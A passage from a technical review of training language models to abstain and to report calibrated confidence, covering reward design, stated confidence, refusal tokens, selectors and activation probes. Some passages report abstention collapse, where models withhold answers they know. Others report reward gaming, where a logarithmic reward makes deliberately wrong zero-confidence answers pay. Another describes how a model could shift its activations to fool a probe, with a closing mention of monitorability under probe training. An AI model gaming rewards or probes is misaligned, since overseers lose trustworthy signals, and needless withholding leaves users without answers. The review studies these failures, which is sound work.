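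Adapting the reward has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues' two-stage training prevented collapse at all three batch sizes because, on questions with a right-or-wrong reward, groups containing only errors and abstentions do not affect training. Arora and colleagues tied the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate, but abstention eventually disappeared. In the 4B model, it rose to about 30% and then fell below 0.5% around step 850.

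Changing the question mix can remove the second condition for collapse. In the earlier example, high-accuracy questions would have to make up at least 81% of the mix if the penalty were 4.5, but only 36% if it were 1. With a high penalty, the mix can therefore include few questions on which the model should learn to abstain.

The effect of adding unanswerable questions is also hard to control. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained search agents on data in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Without a warm-up, the agents abstained on 6%, 29% and 52% of test questions, respectively. With a warm-up, they abstained on only 2%, even when 30% of the training questions were unanswerable.

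If the developer can filter answers before users see them, the safest way to prevent collapse is to have the model always answer during training. If the model must abstain on its own, GracefulRL is the option with the best evidence, provided each group has enough samples to include some successes. An ordinary ternary reward with a penalty of 1 is still reasonable if monitored closely.

### What to log

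Before training, the developer should set aside a few hundred questions that the starting model reliably answers correctly. For a threshold of 0.9, 29 right answers out of 29 are enough to certify a question with 95% confidence. For a threshold of 0.75, 11 out of 11 are enough. The following measurements can then distinguish collapse from useful abstention:

- Coverage on the certified questions. This should stay near 100%, and a rapid fall is the clearest warning of collapse.
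- Accuracy on the same questions when the model has to answer. If it stays high while coverage falls, the model is withholding answers it knows. If both fall, training has damaged its knowledge.
- Abstention at each level of difficulty, using levels fixed before training. In a healthy run, it rises mainly on hard questions.
- The share of groups in which every reply abstains. These groups teach the model nothing, and if the model answers 0.1% of the time, they make up 99% of groups of eight.
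- Average reward beside coverage. A reward that approaches zero from below while coverage falls is typical of collapse.

Che and colleagues' models collapsed within ten steps, so checking every 50 steps would catch a collapse like that too late. The developer should measure coverage at every step early in training and save the weights often. If coverage on the certified questions falls by half while forced-answer accuracy holds steady, it is better to return to earlier saved weights and change the reward, objective or question mix than to wait for a recovery.

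## Letting the user set how sure the model must be

Most of the rewards described so far build a single answering threshold into the model, so a user who needs a different one has to use another model. Kalai and colleagues proposed instead that the user state a threshold t and the model answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. GracefulRL's caution instructions are similar, but they offer only a few settings, described in words. Developers have tried three designs that accept a numerical threshold.

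| Design | What the model produces | How t takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | An answer or "I don't know" | The model decides for itself |
| Stated confidence | An answer and a number | A program withholds answers whose number is below t |
| Special token | A token for answering or declining, then the reply | A program changes how readily the model declines |

### A threshold in the prompt

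In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the prompt design on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each maths problem, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, and used the same rule as the reward. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, even at t = 0, where any guess is worth making. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise of training on so many thresholds at once.

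*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) gives a more specific explanation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the size of the penalty, and so the effect of t, unless the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training, and doubling the group size to 16 did not help.

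Removing the division exposes another problem. The penalty is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so the highest thresholds dominate training. To limit this, He and colleagues multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. If an answer is right with probability p, answering then earns on average

(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (p − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so the multiplication doesn't change the threshold. During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the penalties are large early on and below 1 at the end. The model barely distinguished one threshold from another when b was fixed at 1, and although it did distinguish them when b was fixed at 0, its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

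They trained two Qwen3 models this way on 30,000 questions, half of them maths problems and half from HotpotQA, with thresholds up to 0.9. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of test questions on which the model with 4 billion weights abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still about 9 points too low.

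The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models both had lower average scores across the thresholds than they would have had by always abstaining. The 4-billion model could answer fewer than 5% of those questions correctly. On competition maths, it responded to changes in t as small as 0.01, and its accuracy generally met the threshold. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

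### How a confidence score averages over thresholds

In the second design, the model reports a confidence q with every answer, and training has to reward it for reporting honestly. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 on a right answer and 0.64 on a wrong one.

The Brier score follows from the threshold rule. Multiplying Kalai and colleagues' scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In other words, the model scores c − t if it answers and nothing if it doesn't. Now suppose a program shows the answer whenever q is above t. The answer then scores c − t at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

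∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2

Because c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the Brier score expands to q² − 2cq + c. Substituting this gives

cq − q²/2 = ½ × [c − (q − c)²]

The c inside the bracket doesn't depend on q, so for a given answer, the confidence that does best across all thresholds is the one with the best expected Brier score.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average score is pq − q²/2, which is highest when the reported confidence q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.18 if it reports 0.6, 0.135 if it reports 0.9 and 0.1 if it reports 1. A model that reports p averages p²/2, so giving better answers also raises its score. But this incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds about 0.004, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 adds about 0.044. The extra weight on being right that Che and colleagues recommend would strengthen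 the incentive.

Averaging the original penalties without first multiplying by 1 − t gives a harsher reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a right answer then earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.49 under the Brier version. Both rewards favour honesty in theory, but in their experiments harsher rewards of this kind tended to make models less confident than milder ones did.

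### Training models to state their confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used c − (q − c)² as the reward, which is twice the average derived above. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and then gives its confidence as a number.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model often had good reason for doubt. The table below also gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Each cell gives the result on HotpotQA, followed by the average over six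 datasets that the model had not trained on, covering trivia, maths, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
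| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the improvement in calibration came from lowering the model's confidence overall. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and reports 62.1% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235, close to RLCR's 0.21, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC better measures how useful the confidence is for deciding when to abstain, and RLCR's was a moderate 0.69. It was only 0.58 on HotpotQA when training started from OLMo 2 7B or Qwen3 8B.

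On unfamiliar datasets the ECE was still 0.21, so a user who sets a threshold of 0.8 can't assume that 80% of the answers will be right.

The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

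Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 maths problems. RLCR matched the accuracy of the right-or-wrong reward, at about 73%, and lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR and a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. A short supervised warm-up raised RLCR's AUROC to match the classifier's, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, partly because the model had begun to put arbitrary numbers in its answers. Adding one line to the prompt raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

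The choice of scoring rule can matter a lot. A common alternative replaces the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. With 1 point for a right answer, an honest attempt then averages less than zero whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores exactly zero, so the model does better by giving one. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with this reward stopped guessing and got nothing right, while one trained with the Brier version got 34% right. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell only to 59.5% with the logarithmic reward. But Tan, Lin and colleagues found selective cheating on realistic datasets with rewards that favor it.

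### Confidence learned on maths and used on facts

After the prompt design failed, Wu and colleagues also turned to stated confidence. They averaged the threshold rule over all t and got the same reward as RLCR. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA, whose factual questions are unlike the training problems.

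They also tried reading confidence from the critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. The scores below are points per hundred questions with a penalty of 1, calculated from their results for answers with a confidence of at least 0.5.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | AUROC | Score | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUROC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | −37 | 6.2% | 0.56 | −80 |
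| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | −40 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 18 | 3.1% | 0.73 | −73 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.71 | 40 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 17 |

On maths, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 still scored higher because it could solve more of the problems.

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, and the rise in AUROC on SimpleQA partly supports this. But on at least 40% of the SimpleQA questions, the trained model still gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 or more. A model that always abstained would have scored 40 points higher. The trained model had learned something general about which answers were doubtful, but not how rarely it was right about obscure facts.

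They extended the method to each step of a solution, so that a user could see which steps fall below the threshold. Only the final answer had a label, so they trained on the lowest confidence given to any step. This encourages the model to give its lowest confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. The AUROC for single steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

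A model might report high confidence because it will stick with an answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

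The confidence ratings predicted that later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Confidence calculated from the probability of the chosen option predicted both almost equally well. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, it was also better than the ratings at picking out right answers (0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68).

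A model that simply abstains whenever its rating is low would also show some difference. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The ratings therefore seem to contain something that affects whether the model abstains but has little to do with whether its answer is correct.

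This is a strong objection to asking an ordinary model for its confidence and applying a threshold to the answer. It is weaker against RLCR and similar training, because Kumaran did not test any model trained with a calibration reward, which penalizes confidence scores that reflect readiness to answer rather than correctness. With such training, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA runs and from 0.72 to 0.90 on BeyondAIME.

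The objection probably applies again on subjects the training didn't cover, where no reward has tied the number to correctness. The confident errors on SimpleQA are consistent with this, although ordinary overconfidence would produce them too. Running Kumaran's two-step test on an RLCR model, with both familiar and unfamiliar questions, could distinguish these explanations.

The evidence is also less clear for models that reason at length. The probability of the final option is a poor measure of such a model's knowledge, and stated confidence was better at identifying right answers in four of seven comparisons. Stated confidence may be the best signal available from outside these models, even if it partly measures commitment to an answer.

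### A special token

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, use a token's probability instead of a stated number. They begin every training reply with one of two new tokens, one for replies that decline the request and one for replies that answer it. After training, a program makes the model decline whenever the probability of the declining token exceeds a cut-off T, so raising T makes the model answer more often.

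They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations mixed with about 10,000 examples of declining. Changing T then adjusted the trade-off between declining too often and too rarely, without retraining. When the training data also included about 1,000 questions that resembled the declined ones but should be answered, this trade-off was better than that of a model trained on the same data without the tokens. In another version, each of five reasons for declining had its own token, so a developer could turn off one kind of declining without affecting the others.

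However, the training examples included harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests that the model lacked the means to fulfil. The declining token's probability therefore measures how much a question resembles those examples, so T is not an answering threshold. To connect T to t, a developer could label each training question by whether one sampled answer was right. The token's probability would then estimate the chance of being wrong, and the right value of T would be 1 − t.

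Even then, the model has to choose the token before it has worked out an answer. Kumaran reports that a probe of Gemma 4's internal state could barely predict whether the answer would be correct at the end of the question (AUROC 0.53), but did better just after the answer (0.66). Placing the token after the reasoning might recover some of this information.

### Training the model or training a selector

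Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared a confidence threshold in the prompt with a separate selector that decides which answers to show. They tested Qwen3-14B, without extended reasoning, on short factual questions. At a threshold of t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The reinforcement-learning runs used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

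The four reinforcement-learning arms each sampled eight replies at a time:

- Arm A compared the replies in two groups of four and practised each question at one threshold.
- Arm B was the same but compared all eight replies together.
- Arm C also compared all eight, and practised each question at all three thresholds.
- Arm D copied C's prompts but always used 0.75 in the reward, whatever the prompt stated.

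To train the selector, Terven and colleagues had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. A small set of added weights then learned to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right. The baseline filter prompted the original model to judge whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True". The team calibrated both on 500 other TriviaQA questions.

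The table averages the two test thresholds and, for trained methods, three runs. Scores are points per hundred questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Arm A | −0.94 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.81 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Arm B | −0.12 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.56 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
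| Arm C | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Arm D | −2.67 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.69 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Calibrated filter | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. It scored higher in all three runs. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 20.9%. At 0.65 the two had about the same coverage, but the selector had a lower selective risk, 16.2% against 23.0%.

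When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labelled answers only to rescale the original model's score, the result matched the ordinary filter, so the extra labels alone don't explain the gain. The selector had learned to rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78.

No difference between the four arms was consistent across runs. Arms C and D differ only in whether the reward follows the stated threshold, yet raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about 2 points in both. This small drop must therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

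He and colleagues' results suggest a reason. Terven and colleagues used the same reward with b fixed at 1, and at that setting He and colleagues' model also failed to distinguish thresholds. When every reply in a group attempts an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average removes the shift. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions per run, compared with He and colleagues' 30,000. The Terven experiment is therefore weak evidence about what longer training with a different reward could achieve. It does provide good evidence that a selector is the better choice when computing time is limited. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took about 24 hours in total, while the three selector runs took about 2, plus under 2 hours to prepare the answers.

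On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions that none of the methods were trained on, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were too high. At the 0.85 threshold, only 66% of its answers were right.

Strict grading accounts for some of this. The automatic grader required an exact match, and a human review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 right answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score to about −0.4, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 0.6. The selector may therefore do about as well as always abstaining on these questions, but it has shown no benefit.

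### Choosing a design

He and colleagues were the only ones to compare the prompt design directly with stated confidence using the same training data. They averaged the score over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy fell below the threshold, counted as zero when accuracy met the threshold.

| Model | Method | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
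|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Threshold in the prompt | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| | RLCR with a cut-off | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| Qwen3 30B | Threshold in the prompt | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |
| | RLCR with a cut-off | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |

Neither design is clearly better. The prompt design stayed closer to the requested accuracy with both models, but with the smaller one it lost enough correct answers that it scored lower. RLCR reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.85 had the same effect as one of 0.9.

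For most products, stated confidence or a selector is the safer choice. The model always answers during training, which Che and colleagues argue avoids abstention collapse. The developer can also correct the probabilities later without retraining. If answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right only 60% of the time in a new subject, a simple recalibration can map 0.8 to 0.6. A prompt-trained model gives no probability to correct, although the developer can test which threshold in the prompt gives the accuracy they need.

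A selector suits short factual answers and small training budgets, but it adds a scoring step to every question. A threshold in the prompt makes more sense when the developer can't run a program between the model and its user, as with openly released weights. In every case the developer needs a few hundred labelled questions on the subject people will use the model for, because a threshold of 0.85 that holds on trivia can mean 66% accuracy on search questions.

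## Training abstention on a model's internal signals of correctness

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained uses the model's own processing, not any confidence the model states, to predict whether an answer is right. Internal signals of correctness come in several forms, which differ in the resources they require.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Graded answers needed | Extra cost per question |
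|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Average the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer | None | Almost none |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer and read the probability it gives to "True" | None, or a few worked examples | One short extra pass |
| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers and group them by meaning | None | Several answers plus comparisons |
| Probe | Fit a small classifier to the model's activations | About a thousand | Almost none |

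Activations are the model's internal representations of a text. The simplest probe subtracts the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then scores a new answer by the position of its activations along the resulting direction.

Answer probability is a good signal of correctness on multiple-choice tests, where each option is a single token. In open-ended answers, the probability is spread over many ways of wording the same fact. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) found that length-adjusted answer probability generally did not predict whether open-ended answers were right, even for stronger models.

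### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this work starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The researchers had a model answer a question, then asked it whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own sampled answers improved the estimate further.

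P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. This training adjusted all the model's weights, so P(IK) measures more than a classifier could read from the original model.

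The next table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model. The four training tasks were the first four in the table.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (completing a story) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. Calibration carried over worse than ranking. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low values to almost every question, so a cut-off chosen on trivia would have made it abstain on most questions it could answer. Training on all four tasks fixed this and also improved the ranking on GSM8K, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident on GSM8K.

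### How many graded answers a signal needs

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of learning from graded answers, using Llama 2 and Mistral models. The first was a probe on the frozen model's last layer. The second also trained LoRA weights, so the activations could change. The third used LoRA and asked the model whether the answer was correct.

The third method worked best, especially on open-ended questions, where the frozen probe did much worse. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat prompting and sampling, and was almost as useful as training on 20,000. The gains slowed after about 5,000. Each training run took one to three GPU-days.

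In one comparison, the AUROC averaged 0.72 over six models and the calibration error averaged 10.8%. Without a term that kept the model's predictions close to its original ones, the calibration error was 29.9%. An AUROC of 0.72 is still modest, about the same as in the simulated case where Yona and colleagues found serious drawbacks.

The method gives a confidence estimate but doesn't make the model abstain. It also needs two sets of weights, one for answering and one for judging the answer.

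### Using the signal as a label or a reward

A model can be trained to abstain by using its internal signals of correctness to prepare the training data. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) fits a boundary in the model's activations between true and false statements, then uses it as a confidence classifier to guide fine-tuning. Once fitted, such a classifier can label new questions without reference answers, but the model also learns the classifier's mistakes.

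A model's internal signals can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), one probe finds the checkable claims in a long reply and another predicts which are hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the labels for the second probe. During training, the model tries interventions on the doubtful claims, and the probes score them. The training therefore targets parts of a reply rather than the choice to abstain on a whole question.

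### The [IDK] token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, need no questions or graded answers at all. They add a token, [IDK], to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to [IDK]. The loss is

loss = −(1 − λ) log P(correct token) − λ log P([IDK])

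λ = 0.5 × [1 − P(correct token)/P(top token)]

Suppose the text is "Blaine Willenborg was born in Miami", and the model assigns a probability of 0.10 to "Miami" and 0.40 to "Dallas", its top prediction. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.10/0.40), or 0.375, and the target becomes 62.5% "Miami" and 37.5% [IDK]. If "Miami" had been the top prediction, λ would be zero, and the loss would be the ordinary loss plus a penalty, −log(1 − P([IDK])), for putting any probability on the new token.

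The factor of 0.5 means that [IDK] never gets a larger share of the target than the correct token. [IDK] can still become the model's top prediction, because it is the same token in every example while the correct token varies. If a model can't tell apart ten people born in ten different cities, training on this loss would lead it to assign a probability of about 0.44 to [IDK] and 0.06 to each city.

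Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens and tested it on questions rewritten as unfinished sentences. Each cell gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, calculated from their precision and recall.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 / 48.0 | 35.5 / 64.5 |
| Probability cut-off | 41.1 / 17.3 | 20.6 / 11.3 |
| P(True) | 47.5 / 33.3 | 29.0 / 43.0 |
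| Semantic entropy | 52.5 / 24.1 | 20.4 / 9.3 |
| [IDK] token | 52.0 / 19.7 | 20.5 / 5.7 |

The [IDK] model scores highest on both tests, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3. At a penalty of 3 on PopQA, it is the only model that scores higher than always abstaining would. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed the original model's results by less than half a point, so the improvement did not come from new knowledge.

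Without the factor of 0.5 and the extra penalty, the model learned to predict [IDK] almost everywhere. Even with both, training failed for two very small models, with 70 and 160 million weights, because their starting probability for [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

The loss also treats any wrong prediction as a sign of ignorance, although much ordinary text has no single correct next word. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names, where a wrong prediction is more likely to mean that the model lacks a fact.

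### Training for accuracy and leaving abstention to a probe

A developer can also leave abstention out of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, used a right-or-wrong reward to train three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They then fitted a probe to each trained model and withheld the answers that the probe scored lowest.

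They compared this with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method that rewards abstention. For each comparison, they set the probe's cut-off so that both systems answered the same share of questions. The table gives selective risk, averaged over the three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Method compared | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
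|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The probe system has a clear advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO but only a small one over TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the probe system had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the probe system's risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was slightly higher.

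TruthRL beats a probe on the original model. At a given coverage, a method can lower its risk either by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold. TruthRL chose about as well as semantic entropy applied to the original model at the same coverage: the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those that semantic entropy withheld. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from more accurate answers, a net gain of about 5 right answers for every 100 it gave. Studies that compare an abstention-trained model only with its starting point therefore credit abstention with gains that ordinary training for accuracy could have produced.

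The probe also lets the developer change coverage without retraining. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Wei and colleagues found that the same change moved coverage by about 18 points, but with retrieved documents.

### Training the decision into the model

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works better to read abstention from a model's activations or to train the model to abstain. Their models had to recognise when a passage lacked the information needed to answer a question. This differs from recognising gaps in their own knowledge, but the choice of method is the same.

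One experiment compared a fixed direction in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B with two trained alternatives, LoRA and a small network that edits the activations. The table gives the share of correct decisions, averaged over four datasets.

| Method | Same dataset as training | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
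| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Both trained methods did better than the direction on familiar data, but on other datasets they did worse than simply asking the model. The comparison somewhat favours the direction, because its cut-off on each new dataset was the median score, which is a good choice only because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. The trained methods had no such adjustment.

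In an appendix experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the editing network a third output, "cannot answer", and trained it on 2,000 items from MuSiQue. The model then abstained on 26.9% of the answerable questions in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of likely continuations. Replacing half of the training items with ones from αNLI, a test of choosing between explanations, reduced this to 9.9%. Abstention on answerable αNLI questions also fell, from 26% to 4.7%, but the training data now included αNLI items.

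Training on the second source as well raised accuracy on HellaSwag, counting correct abstentions, from 68.2% to 74.4%. Adjusting the cut-off of the model trained on MuSiQue alone also gave 74.4%, so the extra variety seems to have improved the model's cut-off rather than its ability to recognise missing information. The untrained model reached 78.4% when its prompt included "cannot answer" as an option and its cut-off was adjusted in a similar way.

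Mixing sources is still worthwhile for a developer who has to train abstention into the weights, since it requires nothing extra and works without a program to apply the cut-off. On MuSiQue, mixing lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

### Knowledge or difficulty

An internal signal can predict errors without measuring what the model knows. If a model usually fails on questions about obscure rivers and succeeds on questions about capital cities, a probe that recognises only the topic will have a good AUROC. A model trained to abstain based on that probe would then withhold obscure facts that it does know.

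Kadavath and colleagues looked for this problem in P(IK) using two models of the same size trained on different text. They compared the models on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| Questions | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was 5 to 7 points higher on the questions it got right. This difference is real but small, and it suggests that P(IK) measures more than general difficulty, since otherwise the two models should give each group about the same value. Questions on which two similar models disagree are probably borderline for both, so even a perfect measure might not separate the groups widely.

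Other evidence suggests that P(IK) responds to more than a question's difficulty. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came before the question. Extra text alone doesn't explain such rises, because hints taken from unrelated maths problems lowered P(IK).

The results for frozen probes are less encouraging. Kapoor and colleagues used a different model to turn text into sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries, and trained classifiers on them. These classifiers did about as well as probes on the answering model's own activations. Mistral 7B was also better at predicting Llama 2 7B's errors than Llama 2 7B was.

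In another test, they kept the labels for right and wrong answers but replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones, so only the question could help predict the label. The LoRA method then did about as well as a frozen probe, but much worse than it did with the real answers. A simple probe may therefore rely mostly on the question's topic and difficulty, while LoRA training adds some ability to judge the answer. That ability isn't necessarily self-knowledge, since one model can use it to judge another's answers.

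Developers can easily run the embedding test on their own data. If a classifier that uses only the text predicts correctness as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model's abstention will depend on what it knows.

### When training changes what the probe reads

A probe fitted before training may stop working afterwards, especially when training rewards the probe's score. Suppose the probe scores confidence by how far the activations lie along one direction. The model could raise that score by shifting its activations in that direction, without learning anything or changing any answers. An equal shift on every question would ruin the score's calibration but preserve the ranking of questions by confidence, while unequal shifts would damage both.

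Even training that doesn't use the probe can degrade it. When Luo and colleagues trained their editing network only to improve answers, the fixed direction's AUROC on HellaSwag fell from 0.919 to 0.836 in a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 0.016 in one with 7 billion. A second small network, trained without labels to reconstruct the unedited activations, recovered 63% of the drop in the smaller model.

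*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that fine-tuning on HotpotQA made a model fabricate more answers, but probes fitted to the original model still worked on the fine-tuned model without retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy often made its answer probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy weaker signals of correctness, but a probe refitted to the trained model still worked well.

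Using the probe's score in training is a harder test. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this for safety and honesty, with probes that are either frozen or continuously updated, and reports that new activations still reveal the targeted property. It is still uncertain whether the same is true of signals of correctness.

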